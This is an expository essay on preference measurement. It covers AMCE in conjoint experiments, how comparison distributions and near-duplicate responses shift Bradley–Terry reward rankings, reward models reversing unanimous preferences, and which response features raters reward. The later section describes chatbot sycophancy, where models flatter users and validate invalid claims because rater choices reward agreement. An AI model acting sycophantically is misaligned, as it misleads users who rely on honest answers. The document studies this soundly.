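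The hospital pledge is the reverse case, and the majority votes in the table support the argument. Candidates who make the pledge lose all four contests against otherwise identical opponents, but they win 10 of the other 12. When the candidates come from different parties, government and opposition supporters vote along party lines. Neither group is a majority, so the locals decide, and the candidate with the pledge wins all eight of these contests. A campaign adviser who knew only that 70% of voters opposed the pledge would wrongly advise candidates against making it.

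Bansak and colleagues show that the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected vote share. This holds in elections where the candidates have the same mix of attributes as the profiles in the experiment and the voters are like the respondents. It holds regardless of how strongly people disagree, whether they like an attribute only in combination with another, or how the electoral system turns votes into seats. With more than two candidates, it still holds if the experiment shows as many profiles at a time as there are candidates in the election.

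The proof is simple because the experiment is a simulated election and the vote share is the fraction of respondents who pick a candidate. Making the simulation resemble the actual election is harder. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that respondents choose between hypothetical candidates and that the result can depend on the choice of profile distribution.

They also defend the AMCE on practical grounds, since researchers can estimate it without a model of how people decide. This works because the average of everyone's individual effects equals the difference between two averages. The number of people with a positive effect can't be calculated this way, because a researcher rarely sees how the same person would choose in the same contest with and without the attribute.

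Medical trials have the same limitation. A drug that saves a few lives but gives many people mild side effects can improve average long-term health while leaving most patients slightly worse off. Few doctors would call the average effect meaningless for that reason, and Bansak and colleagues argue that the AMCE shouldn't be dismissed for it either.

The comparison is fair as a defence of averages, but it makes the AMCE look too much like a measure of welfare. A trial can measure years of life on the same scale for every patient, whereas a conjoint experiment records only choices.

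### What counts as a strong preference

The AMCE measures strength by how often an attribute decides a voter's choice. The pledge decides a local's vote whenever the candidates differ on it, so a local who barely prefers the pledge makes the same choices as one whose life depends on the hospital.

The AMCE therefore reflects how much the locals care about the hospital compared with experience and party, but not compared with how much other voters care about it, which mean utility would require.

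It also depends on which other attributes the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher leaves out party, and voters treat the candidates as equal in that respect. Government and opposition supporters now look at experience first and the pledge second. The pledge lowers a candidate's chance with them by 25 points instead of 12.5, and its AMCE becomes

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 25 = −2.5 points

The AMCE has changed sign, although no voter has a different opinion of the hospital. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to predict vote shares, because removing party labels changes the contest. It is awkward for anyone who wants to read the AMCE as a fact about what people value.

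Maskin uses several scenarios to argue for inferring strength of preference from rankings. In one, 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x wins with 245 points per 100 voters, while y gets 210 and z gets 145. In another scenario, the 45% rank the candidates x, y, z instead, and y wins with 255 points to 245 for x. Every voter's preference between x and y is the same in both scenarios, with 55% preferring y.

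Maskin thinks the change of winner is justified. The argument assumes an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three candidates, and so treats every assignment of utilities to them as equally likely. If a voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is the whole distance from that voter's highest utility to the lowest. If the voter ranks z above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. On average, then, a voter who ranks z between x and y cares more about the choice between x and y than a voter who doesn't.

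In the hospital example, this reasoning favours the locals, because they rank three other candidates between any two who differ only in the pledge, while the other voters rank none. But the assumption behind it fits a conjoint experiment poorly, because the researcher built the candidates from a list of attributes and the observer therefore knows something about them. Many voters would probably like two candidates with the same party and experience about equally. As with chatbot responses, the number of candidates ranked between them also depends partly on which other attributes are on the list.

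Nehring (2018) makes a related criticism of Borda count, finding it implausibly sensitive to adding near-copies of existing options, or options that everyone considers worse than a particular alternative. Maskin's candidate z is an option of the second kind, since every voter in both scenarios prefers x to z. Yet the winner depends on whether some voters rank z above or below y. Someone who accepts Maskin's reasoning will treat those rankings as useful evidence, while someone who shares Nehring's worry will object that the result depends on which candidates happened to stand.

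### Winning elections and counting supporters

For researchers who want something other than vote share, Bansak and colleagues also define two estimands, the probability of winning a majority and the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute.

We can see the difference in the hospital example by arranging the voters' choices in a grid, with a row for each voter and a column for each of the 16 contests between a candidate with the pledge and one without it. Each cell holds a 1 if the voter picks the candidate with the pledge and a 0 otherwise.

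- Averaging all the cells gives 56.25%, the average vote share of candidates with the pledge in these contests.
- To find the probability of winning, average each column first and check whether it exceeds one half. Candidates with the pledge win 10 of the 16 columns, or 62.5%.
- To find the fraction of voters who prefer the pledge, average each row first and check whether it exceeds one half. Only the locals' rows do, so the answer is 30%.

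Both alternatives require the whole grid, or a good estimate of it, because they apply a cut-off at one half before the final average. Real experiments fill in very few cells. With eight attributes of two levels each, a contest between a woman and a man can pair any of 128 women with any of 128 men. Bansak and colleagues put the number of possible contests at 16,383. Even if every task pairs a woman with a man, 1,000 respondents completing 20 tasks each would provide barely more than one choice per contest, which is too few to judge who would win a majority.

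A model can fill the gaps in the data needed to estimate the probability of winning. It can borrow information from similar contests and pool the choices of all respondents, since every respondent counts towards the result of each contest. Bansak and colleagues ran simulations that suggest this is feasible. They also recommend adapting the experiment to its purpose, for instance by always pairing a woman with a man and randomising the other attributes.

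The fraction of supporters is much harder to estimate, because each row contains only one person. In the candidate survey described earlier, each respondent saw 15 pairs. If the pledge were one of the attributes, only one candidate would have made it in about seven of those pairs. A government supporter picks the candidate with the pledge in 6 of the 16 possible contests, because party and experience usually matter more. In seven contests drawn at random, this voter has a 24% chance of picking the candidate with the pledge at least four times and so looking like a supporter of it.

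Opposition supporters make the same number of misleading choices. An analyst who classified each respondent by what they chose most often would therefore estimate that about 47% favour the pledge, when the true share is 30%. Recruiting more respondents would not correct this, because each new respondent would be just as easy to misclassify. For an attribute like handedness, which rarely decides a choice, the estimate would be close to 50% whatever the true share.

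Bansak and colleagues suggest asking people directly about the attribute instead. A question such as "Should candidates promise to keep the hospital open?" easily measures whether people favor or oppose the promise, but not what they would give up for it, which the conjoint experiment was meant to measure.

### Estimating individual preferences

Several researchers have tried to estimate how effects differ between individuals within the conjoint design. In 2022 Kirill Zhirkov proposed calculating a separate marginal effect for each respondent, with some changes to the tasks and a measure of the uncertainty in each estimate. He tried this in a partial replication of an experiment on which immigrants to admit. Such estimates can show how widely opinions vary, and whether people who care about one attribute also tend to care about another. *How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*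 (Robinson and Duch, 2023) uses machine learning to estimate how effects vary between people.

Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, go further by adding a model of choice. Each respondent gives every attribute a weight, the weights add up to a score for each profile, and the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in scores into a probability. A neural network predicts the weights from respondent characteristics such as party, age and education. This lets the model use the choices of similar people instead of relying on one person's few choices.

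They applied their model to an experiment in which 1,191 people each compared three pairs of candidates. The average effect of gender was small and not statistically significant, yet the model estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates, other things equal. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical respondent's scores, compared with 66% for the candidate's policy agenda. If the estimate is right, gender here resembles handedness, in that most people share a preference but it rarely decides their vote.

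Describing a candidate as empathetic had an equally small average effect, but respondents were divided on it. The model estimated that 49% favoured such candidates and 51% opposed them, with support at 56% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans. An AMCE near zero can therefore come from a mild preference that most people share or from opposing preferences that cancel out.

The 83% is closer to the share of people who belong to groups that favour women on average than to the share who favour women themselves. Acharya and colleagues explain that the model estimates the average preference of people with the same recorded characteristics, not each individual's preference. Suppose that in every such group 60% preferred women and 40% preferred men, all equally strongly. Each group's average would favour women, so the model would count everyone as preferring women, and the estimate would be 100%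 instead of 60%. This averaging may also partly explain the model's finding that every respondent favours hard-working candidates.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates track real opinions. In a survey on income tax, Acharya and colleagues compared the model's estimates with respondents' separately stated ideal tax rates. Among 401 respondents, the two measures of how steeply rates should rise with income had a correlation of 0.37, which is well above zero but too weak to support confident statements about particular people. Acharya and colleagues also note that no established way yet exists to calculate the uncertainty of a figure like 83%.

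The method is more convincing where it separates the direction of a preference from its strength. In an experiment on democratic norms, it estimated that fewer than 5% of respondents favoured any of seven undemocratic actions, such as prosecuting journalists, but that 40% of liberals and 88% of conservatives would accept a candidate from their own party who prosecuted journalists. A study of votes alone could easily make these people look indifferent to press freedom.

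### Preferences, selection and subgroups

Whether the AMCE is the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (Ganter, 2023) distinguishes questions about who gets selected from questions about what people prefer. Ganter reviewed 61 political science articles that used forced-choice conjoint experiments and found that none asked purely about selection, nine asked about both, and the rest asked about preferences. All but two used the AMCE or a measure derived from it.

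Bansak and colleagues came to a different conclusion from their own review. Of 82 articles on voting in four journals, 87% studied vote shares or individual vote choice. The two reviews are compatible, because Bansak and colleagues looked at voting research in general, while Ganter looked only at conjoint experiments, including many on immigration, housing and taxes. Many people who run conjoint experiments still seem to want to know what respondents like, and the vote-share defence is irrelevant to that question.

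Ganter's alternative, the average component preference (ACP), uses only comparisons between profiles that differ on the attribute, and measures how far the choice share departs from 50%. This avoids a problem with the AMCE, whose maximum depends on how many levels an attribute has. If the levels are equally likely, an attribute that always decides the choice has a maximum AMCE of 50 points with two levels but 90 points with ten, because the two profiles are then less likely to share a level.

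The ACP does not solve the problem that Abramson and colleagues raised. Candidates with the hospital pledge get 56.25% of the vote against candidates without it, so the pledge's ACP is +6.25 points, the same as its AMCE. Ganter calls this quantity a preference, but it combines the direction of voters' preferences with their strength, so it is positive even though 70% of voters oppose the pledge.

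Splitting respondents into groups is another common way to find differences that an average hides. It would help here, since the separate AMCEs would be +50 for locals and −12.5 for everyone else. But comparing AMCEs between groups can mislead, because an AMCE is always relative to a baseline level, and two groups may feel differently about the baseline. Thomas Leeper, Sara Hobolt and James Tilley described this problem in work that *When Subgroup Comparisons Mislead* summarises.

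Suppose candidates are equally likely to be teachers, lawyers or executives, and two groups of respondents choose them at these rates:

| Occupation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 50% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 60% |
| Executive | 40% | 40% |

Both groups choose executives 40% of the time, but their AMCEs for executives differ because the groups choose teachers and lawyers at different rates. With teachers as the baseline, the AMCE for executives is −20 points in group 1 and −10 in group 2, so group 1 appears to dislike executives more. With lawyers as the baseline, the AMCEs would be −10 and −20, and group 2 would appear to dislike them more. Comparing the choice rates themselves, which survey researchers call marginal means, avoids the problem.

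### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept the mathematics. Bansak and colleagues tell researchers not to infer a majority preference from a positive AMCE, and say the AMCE was never designed to measure one.

Abramson and colleagues disagree with Bansak and colleagues about how much this matters. According to Bansak and colleagues, Abramson and colleagues conclude that the AMCE is largely uninformative about questions that interest political scientists. That is too harsh if the question is how an attribute affects votes, as the hospital pledge's record in elections shows. But Bansak and colleagues dismiss the fraction of supporters too quickly, on the grounds that election scholars have shown little interest in it. Someone who asks what a group values often wants to know how many of its members hold a view, even if it seldom changes their choices.

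Abramson and colleagues have the stronger case when they criticize how researchers often describe AMCE results. "Voters prefer candidates who support the hospital" sounds like a claim about most voters, which an AMCE alone can rarely justify.

### Writing about a positive AMCE

For the hospital pledge, with its AMCE of 6.25 points, an analyst may write:

- "On average, making the pledge raised a candidate's chance of getting a respondent's vote by about 6 percentage points, against opponents drawn at random from the experiment."
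- "In elections with the same mix of candidates and voters as the experiment, the pledge would raise a candidate's expected vote share by about 6 points."

The following sentences do not follow from the AMCE, and in the example most of them are false.

| An analyst may not write | In the example |
|---|---|
| "Most voters want candidates to make the pledge." | 30% do. |
| "Supporters of the pledge outnumber opponents by 6 points." | Opponents outnumber supporters by 40 points. |
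| "Candidates who make the pledge lead opponents who don't by 6 points." | Their average lead is 12.5 points. |
| "The pledge raises a candidate's chance of winning an election by 6 points." | It raises the chance of beating a random opponent by 12.5 points. |
| "The pledge matters only a little to voters." | It matters more than anything else to 30% of them. |
| "Voters would be better off on average if the hospital stayed open." | The choices don't reveal this. |

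## Checking how the compared responses and the form of the model shape the result

Average win rates and AMCEs can each change when the opponents change, even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

In the A, B, C example, where 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the fitted scores put B first if all pairs are compared equally often. A chatbot rarely gives different answers equally often, so a developer who samples its responses will usually compare some pairs much more than others.

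### When B stops coming first

Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, and A, B and C make up shares a, b and c of the draws. Sometimes a response comes up against itself, which counts as a tie. Then

average win rate of A = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c

average win rate of B = 0.4a + 0.5b + 1.0c

Against an opponent that is A or B, A does 10 percentage points better than B does. Against C, B does 40 points better. Since a + b = 1 − c, B's overall lead is

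0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1

This is positive exactly when c is greater than 0.2, so B ranks above A only if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, regardless of how the rest divide between A and B.

The table shows three cases in which A and B are equally common. The last column describes a chatbot optimised against the fitted scores with a penalty weight of τ = 0.1.

| Share of C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Optimised chatbot |
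|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | Produces A 8 times as often as B |
| 20% | 56% | 56% | Produces both equally often |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | Produces B 21 times as often as A |

The ties carry no information about raters, but the averages must include them. Without them, A's average would cover only comparisons with B and C, and B's only comparisons with A and C. If A and B are not equally common, those averages can rank A and B differently from the fitted scores.

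Although C is no rater's favourite, how often it appears determines whether A or B wins. A developer could change the winner just by improving the chatbot. If an early version produces C a third of the time and a later one a tenth of the time, B wins in comparisons sampled from the early version and A wins in those sampled from the later one.

The definition of the quantity being estimated therefore has to include the distribution of comparison responses. Writing "B has a higher average win rate than A against responses sampled from the early version" instead of "raters prefer B" specifies that distribution and lets someone else check the claim.

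### Unrealistic opponents in conjoint experiments

Conjoint researchers set the distribution of comparisons themselves, and most make every level of an attribute equally likely to appear. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% did this. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of distribution.

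Uniform randomisation can produce candidates who are very unlike real politicians. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each saw 10 pairs of hypothetical candidates for President or Congress. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates in the experiment were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Among 296 real Republican legislators, an anti-abortion group's scorecard listed one as pro-choice and two as neutral.

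The original experiment found that being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress. The estimates changed when de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the candidates the characteristics of actual legislators:

| Candidates for Congress | AMCE of being female, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Like Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
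| Like Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

For presidential candidates, the effect of gender was −2.42 points under the uniform distribution and similar under the realistic ones. Gender had much the same effect whatever these candidates' other attributes were, so changing the mix of candidates made little difference to the average. An AMCE changes only if the new distribution gives more weight to profiles for which the attribute has a different effect.

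In the congressional results, party accounted for less than 20% of the shift for Democratic candidates. The rest came from many attributes, including positions on military spending, so splitting the original results by party would have missed most of the shift.

The intervals in the table are narrower than the original data support. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original choices, treated it as the truth, and simulated new experiments with realistic candidates. When they estimated the effects directly from the original data, the uncertainty was much greater. For both offices combined, the estimates were −2.87 points for Republicans and +2.84 for Democrats, and both intervals included zero.

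Researchers do better to choose the distribution before running the experiment. If they have data on real candidates, they can draw whole profiles from it, which preserves the usual combinations of attributes. If they know only how common each attribute is, they can draw the attributes separately at those rates. This gives the right AMCE as long as there are no interactions among three or more attributes. A researcher interested mainly in gender can randomise gender evenly and draw everything else from the real data, which often gives a more precise estimate.

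Sometimes there is no real distribution to match. De la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Peterson on whether voters rely less on party when they know more about the candidates. They compared a setting where voters see each attribute other than party 20% of the time with one where they see it 80% of the time. A developer who doesn't know what future chatbots will produce could similarly refit the reward model under several plausible mixtures of responses.

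### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in different words, which can change the comparison distribution by accident. Suppose a sample contains four wordings of A, four of B and one of C, all equally likely to be drawn. C's share is one in nine, and A comes first. Adding a second wording of C raises its share to 20% and A and B tie, while adding a third puts B first.

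Voting theorists call near-copies like these clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to them. In their counterexample, three responses have average win rates of 53%, 50% and 47%. Adding an exact copy of the third response changes these rates to 51%, 53% and 48%, so the second response now ranks first. This happens because the second response beats the third 64% of the time, while the first beats the third only 45% of the time.

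Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each response a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Responses in a crowded region get small weights. The new loss adds up, over all pairs,

w(first response) × w(second response) × logistic loss on the pair

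plus a penalty on large scores that uses the same weights. The fitted scores then rank responses by a weighted average win rate.

To illustrate the weights, Procaccia and colleagues place three responses at three corners of a square, which gives the responses weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of the third response. The third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, and the first two responses now have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the weights of the other responses change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the scores become equally stable, provided similar responses have similar utility for every rater.

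They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played raters with different tastes. With standard training, romance got the highest average score. After the researchers added restaurant descriptions that closely resembled the food descriptions, standard training ranked art first, but the weighted scores barely changed. The demonstration used simulated raters and deliberately separate topics, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice.

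The weights depend on which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a chosen embedding (a representation of each text as a list of numbers), a measure of distance and a space of possible responses. Two pieces of medical advice that differ by the word "not" may have similar embeddings even though they mean opposite things.

The weights don't produce a neutral ranking either. In the A, B, C example, B would come first whenever the region around C took up more than 20% of the space. In the Paris test, the space was a cube that included many points that didn't correspond to any sensible answer. The method was also robust with a narrower space, but a developer still has to choose which space to use.

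Whether clones should count less depends on what the comparison is for. If a developer wants to know how a new answer would fare against what the chatbot usually says, a common answer should count as often as it occurs. If the aim is to compare distinct answers, the number of paraphrases of each answer is irrelevant.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model cannot adjust each response's score independently, because it calculates all the scores from the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that, for this reason, a model that scores responses with a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a preference that all raters share. The result holds for the logistic loss and many other convex losses, so switching to another standard loss would not prevent the reversal.

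In an example with the same geometry, responses D, E, F and G differ in detail and warmth. Eighty percent of raters prefer the response with the highest total of the two. The other 20% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. D and E come up twice as often as F and G.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Ranking by the 80% | Ranking by the 20% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
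| D | 41 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1.91 |
| E | 21 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1.03 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.03 |

Everyone prefers G to F. G has one point less detail and two points more warmth, so it has the higher total that the larger group prefers and the lower detail that the smaller group prefers. But the best-fitting model gives each point of detail 0.044 and each point of warmth 0.008, so it scores G slightly lower than F. A model that gave each response its own score would score G higher, because G has a higher average win rate.

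To put G above F, a point of warmth would have to be worth more than half a point of detail. Raising the weight on warmth would widen the gap between D and F, which is already too large, since the model predicts that 87% of raters choose D and only 80% do. Lowering the weight on detail would narrow the gap between D and E, which is already too small, since the model predicts 71% for D and the true share is also 80%. The mistake about F and G adds very little to the loss by comparison, because the loss on that pair is 0.71 and would be 0.69 if the two had equal scores.

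*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Disagreement among raters keeps the score gaps from growing without limit. Comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences have the most influence on how the model allocates these limited gaps. The comparison between F and G has little influence because it is rare and involves a small difference, even though it is the only one on which all raters agree.

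The error in this example is small. With τ = 0.1, a chatbot that started out producing F and G equally often would end up producing F about 1.3 times as often as G. The original proof also uses a pair with nearly identical features. A reversal would matter more if the features barely reflected something raters cared about a great deal, such as one wrong digit in a dose of medicine.

### Whether larger models have the same problem

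Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible does not by itself guarantee a solution. They extend the result to scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters.

Their proofs place enough other responses around the unanimous pair to determine how the function behaves there, so it cannot rank the pair as all the raters do. Constraining a more flexible model this way takes more responses. The construction for polynomials uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Every model of these kinds therefore fails on some dataset, but a larger model may succeed on a dataset where a simple one fails.

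Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Fixed features are also a simplification, since developers usually train the whole network. A large reward model may well be flexible enough to fit almost every comparison in its training data, but it could still make this kind of mistake on new responses. Existence proofs can't show how often large trained models reverse unanimous preferences, so this has to be measured.

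Perfect agreement among thousands of raters is also rare. Halpern and colleagues think the failure is worth studying anyway, because a rule that overrides a unanimous preference ignores the strongest possible consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training on a short list of written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. If each principle counts as a voter, unanimity is much more common, and a response that is worse than another on every principle could still get the higher score.

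Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum of features respects unanimity if the voters don't all have identical preferences and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. In the example above, rescaling every difference to the same length puts G back above F. Real responses will never cover all directions evenly, so the theorem is mainly a reason to check the data for large imbalances.

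The other option is to change the rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a linear rule, based on Copeland's and taken from the 2024 paper, that respects both unanimous and majority preferences, and examines what is lost by imposing such requirements. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that agreement with majorities is always desirable. With two groups of voters, their version of the requirement would make the reward switch completely from one group's view to the other's when the second group's share passed 50%.

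### Checks on a comparison dataset

An analyst should first find out how the pairs were formed. For chatbot data, this means recording which models wrote the responses and with what settings, how many responses each prompt received, and whether anyone filtered them or deliberately paired strong responses with weak ones. For a conjoint experiment, it means recording the probability of each attribute level and any combinations the researcher ruled out. Without this information, nobody can tell which alternatives an average win rate was measured against.

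The next step is to refit the model under other plausible distributions of compared responses. Each comparison is weighted by how often such a pair would occur in the new distribution, divided by how often it occurs in the data. If the ranking changes, it helps to report at what point, because "B leads if C makes up more than 20% of responses" is more informative than either ranking alone.

Reweighting can make the estimates much less precise. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

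(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 of 1,000 comparisons are of a kind that would make up 90% of the new distribution, those 100 each get a weight of 9 and the other 900 each get a weight of 1/9. The effective sample size is then only about 123. Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of comparisons that are missing from the data.

To check for near-duplicates, an analyst can group similar responses, treat each group as one response and refit the model. Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping because a chatbot response often appears in only one comparison, while a group of similar responses appears in many. It is worth trying several definitions of similarity and checking them against the raters' choices, since near-duplicates should win about equally often against the same opponents.

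Finally, the analyst can collect the pairs on which every rater agreed and count how many the reward model ranks the other way. A few labels per pair are not enough to establish unanimity. If the population is split 70–30, five randomly chosen raters will all agree 17% of the time, and ten will all agree about 3% of the time. Where a dataset has separate labels for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the analyst can also look for responses that win on every quality but still get the lower score from the reward model.

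When the reward model reverses a pair on which the raters were unanimous, the analyst can look for the cause by fitting a separate score to each response using the same comparisons, if there are enough of them. If the separate scores rank the pair correctly, the likely cause is the form of the reward model or the way the developer trained it. If they also reverse the pair, a more flexible model probably won't help, and the analyst should check which other responses each one was compared with.

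## Judging whether the features that raters reward are values

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. When they read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters probably disliked the irrelevance. Three quarters of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, which also makes indifference to the environment a less likely explanation.

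Before concluding that raters value a feature of the responses they pick, an analyst has to show that the feature itself caused the choices, not something that tends to accompany it. The analyst also has to show that the raters chose the feature because they value it, meaning that they would treat it as a reason in other situations too and would stand by that on reflection. If a rater picks a confident answer in the mistaken belief that it is true, the confidence may well have caused the choice, but the rater values truth rather than confidence.

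### Agreement with the user

The most studied feature of this kind is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters' choices encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A feature φ counts as +1 if the first response has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight α:

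P(a rater picks the first response) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

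No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 56%. But small effects add up, so if five features each had an effect that large, a response ahead on all five would win 77% of the time.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so this result alone doesn't show that raters like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates flattery from justified agreement by using a language model to judge whether each claim by a user was valid, and to score each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). In a test on 299 responses, the model agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

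They then calculated how much more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Many pairs were tied. Among the rest, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. The gap also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
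|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

No single attitude to agreement fits all three groups of raters. Raters in HH-RLHF rewarded agreement much more when users had their facts right than when users were wrong on a moral or interpersonal question. Chatbot Arena voters did the reverse. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

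Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its comparisons explains part of the difference. HH-RLHF paid crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public site that ranks models, and Community Alignment recruited raters to study diverse values. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing the datasets can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

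Even if every rater chose sensibly, training could produce a sycophantic chatbot. When most of the users' claims in a dataset are correct, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user, but the reward model may learn only that raters prefer agreement.

Raters may also reward some forms of agreement and not others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but the study found no difference between preferred and rejected responses in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. Raters may want a chatbot to be kind to someone in trouble without wanting it to endorse that person's account of the problem.

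### Features that nobody chose in advance

Sharma and colleagues could only find effects for the 23 features on their list. Movva and colleagues instead derive the features from the data. They represent each response as a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other in each pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network describes each difference with only a few features, about four out of a possible 32. A language model then reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and writes a short description of that feature. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if it also fits pairs that the language model hasn't seen.

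Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes a response's win rate when the difference in word count stays the same. Movva and colleagues did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
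| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
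| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The effect of a feature on a response's win rate can change direction between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters penalised refusals, while HH-RLHF raters penalised responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. General claims such as "people like humour" or "people dislike refusals" would therefore summarise these results poorly.

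Raters can also express a preference only about features that differ between responses. If both responses in every pair were equally formal, the data could not show whether people like formality, however many raters took part. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in topic and content.

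Named features capture much of what is predictable about the choices, but not all of it. In predicting choices, the features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Movva and colleagues also looked at 5,000 pairs for which the rater had written an explanation. The explanation matched at least one of the features active in the pair in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So the features are often related to the reasons raters give, although much of the matching would happen by chance.

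Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used four simple measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. Ten models trained on the text of HH-RLHF alone had AUCs below 0.74, and adding the measurements raised the AUC to as much as 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect by itself, but interactions between them influenced the predictions. This makes sense for refusals, which are good answers to some requests and bad answers to others, so their average effect doesn't describe either case.

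Another approach summarises a dataset as a list of written rules. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to propose rules, such as "select the more polite output", that would explain individual comparisons. They merge near-duplicates, test how well each rule predicts the raters' choices, and keep the most predictive rules as a "constitution". A language model then tries to reproduce the original choices by following the constitution.

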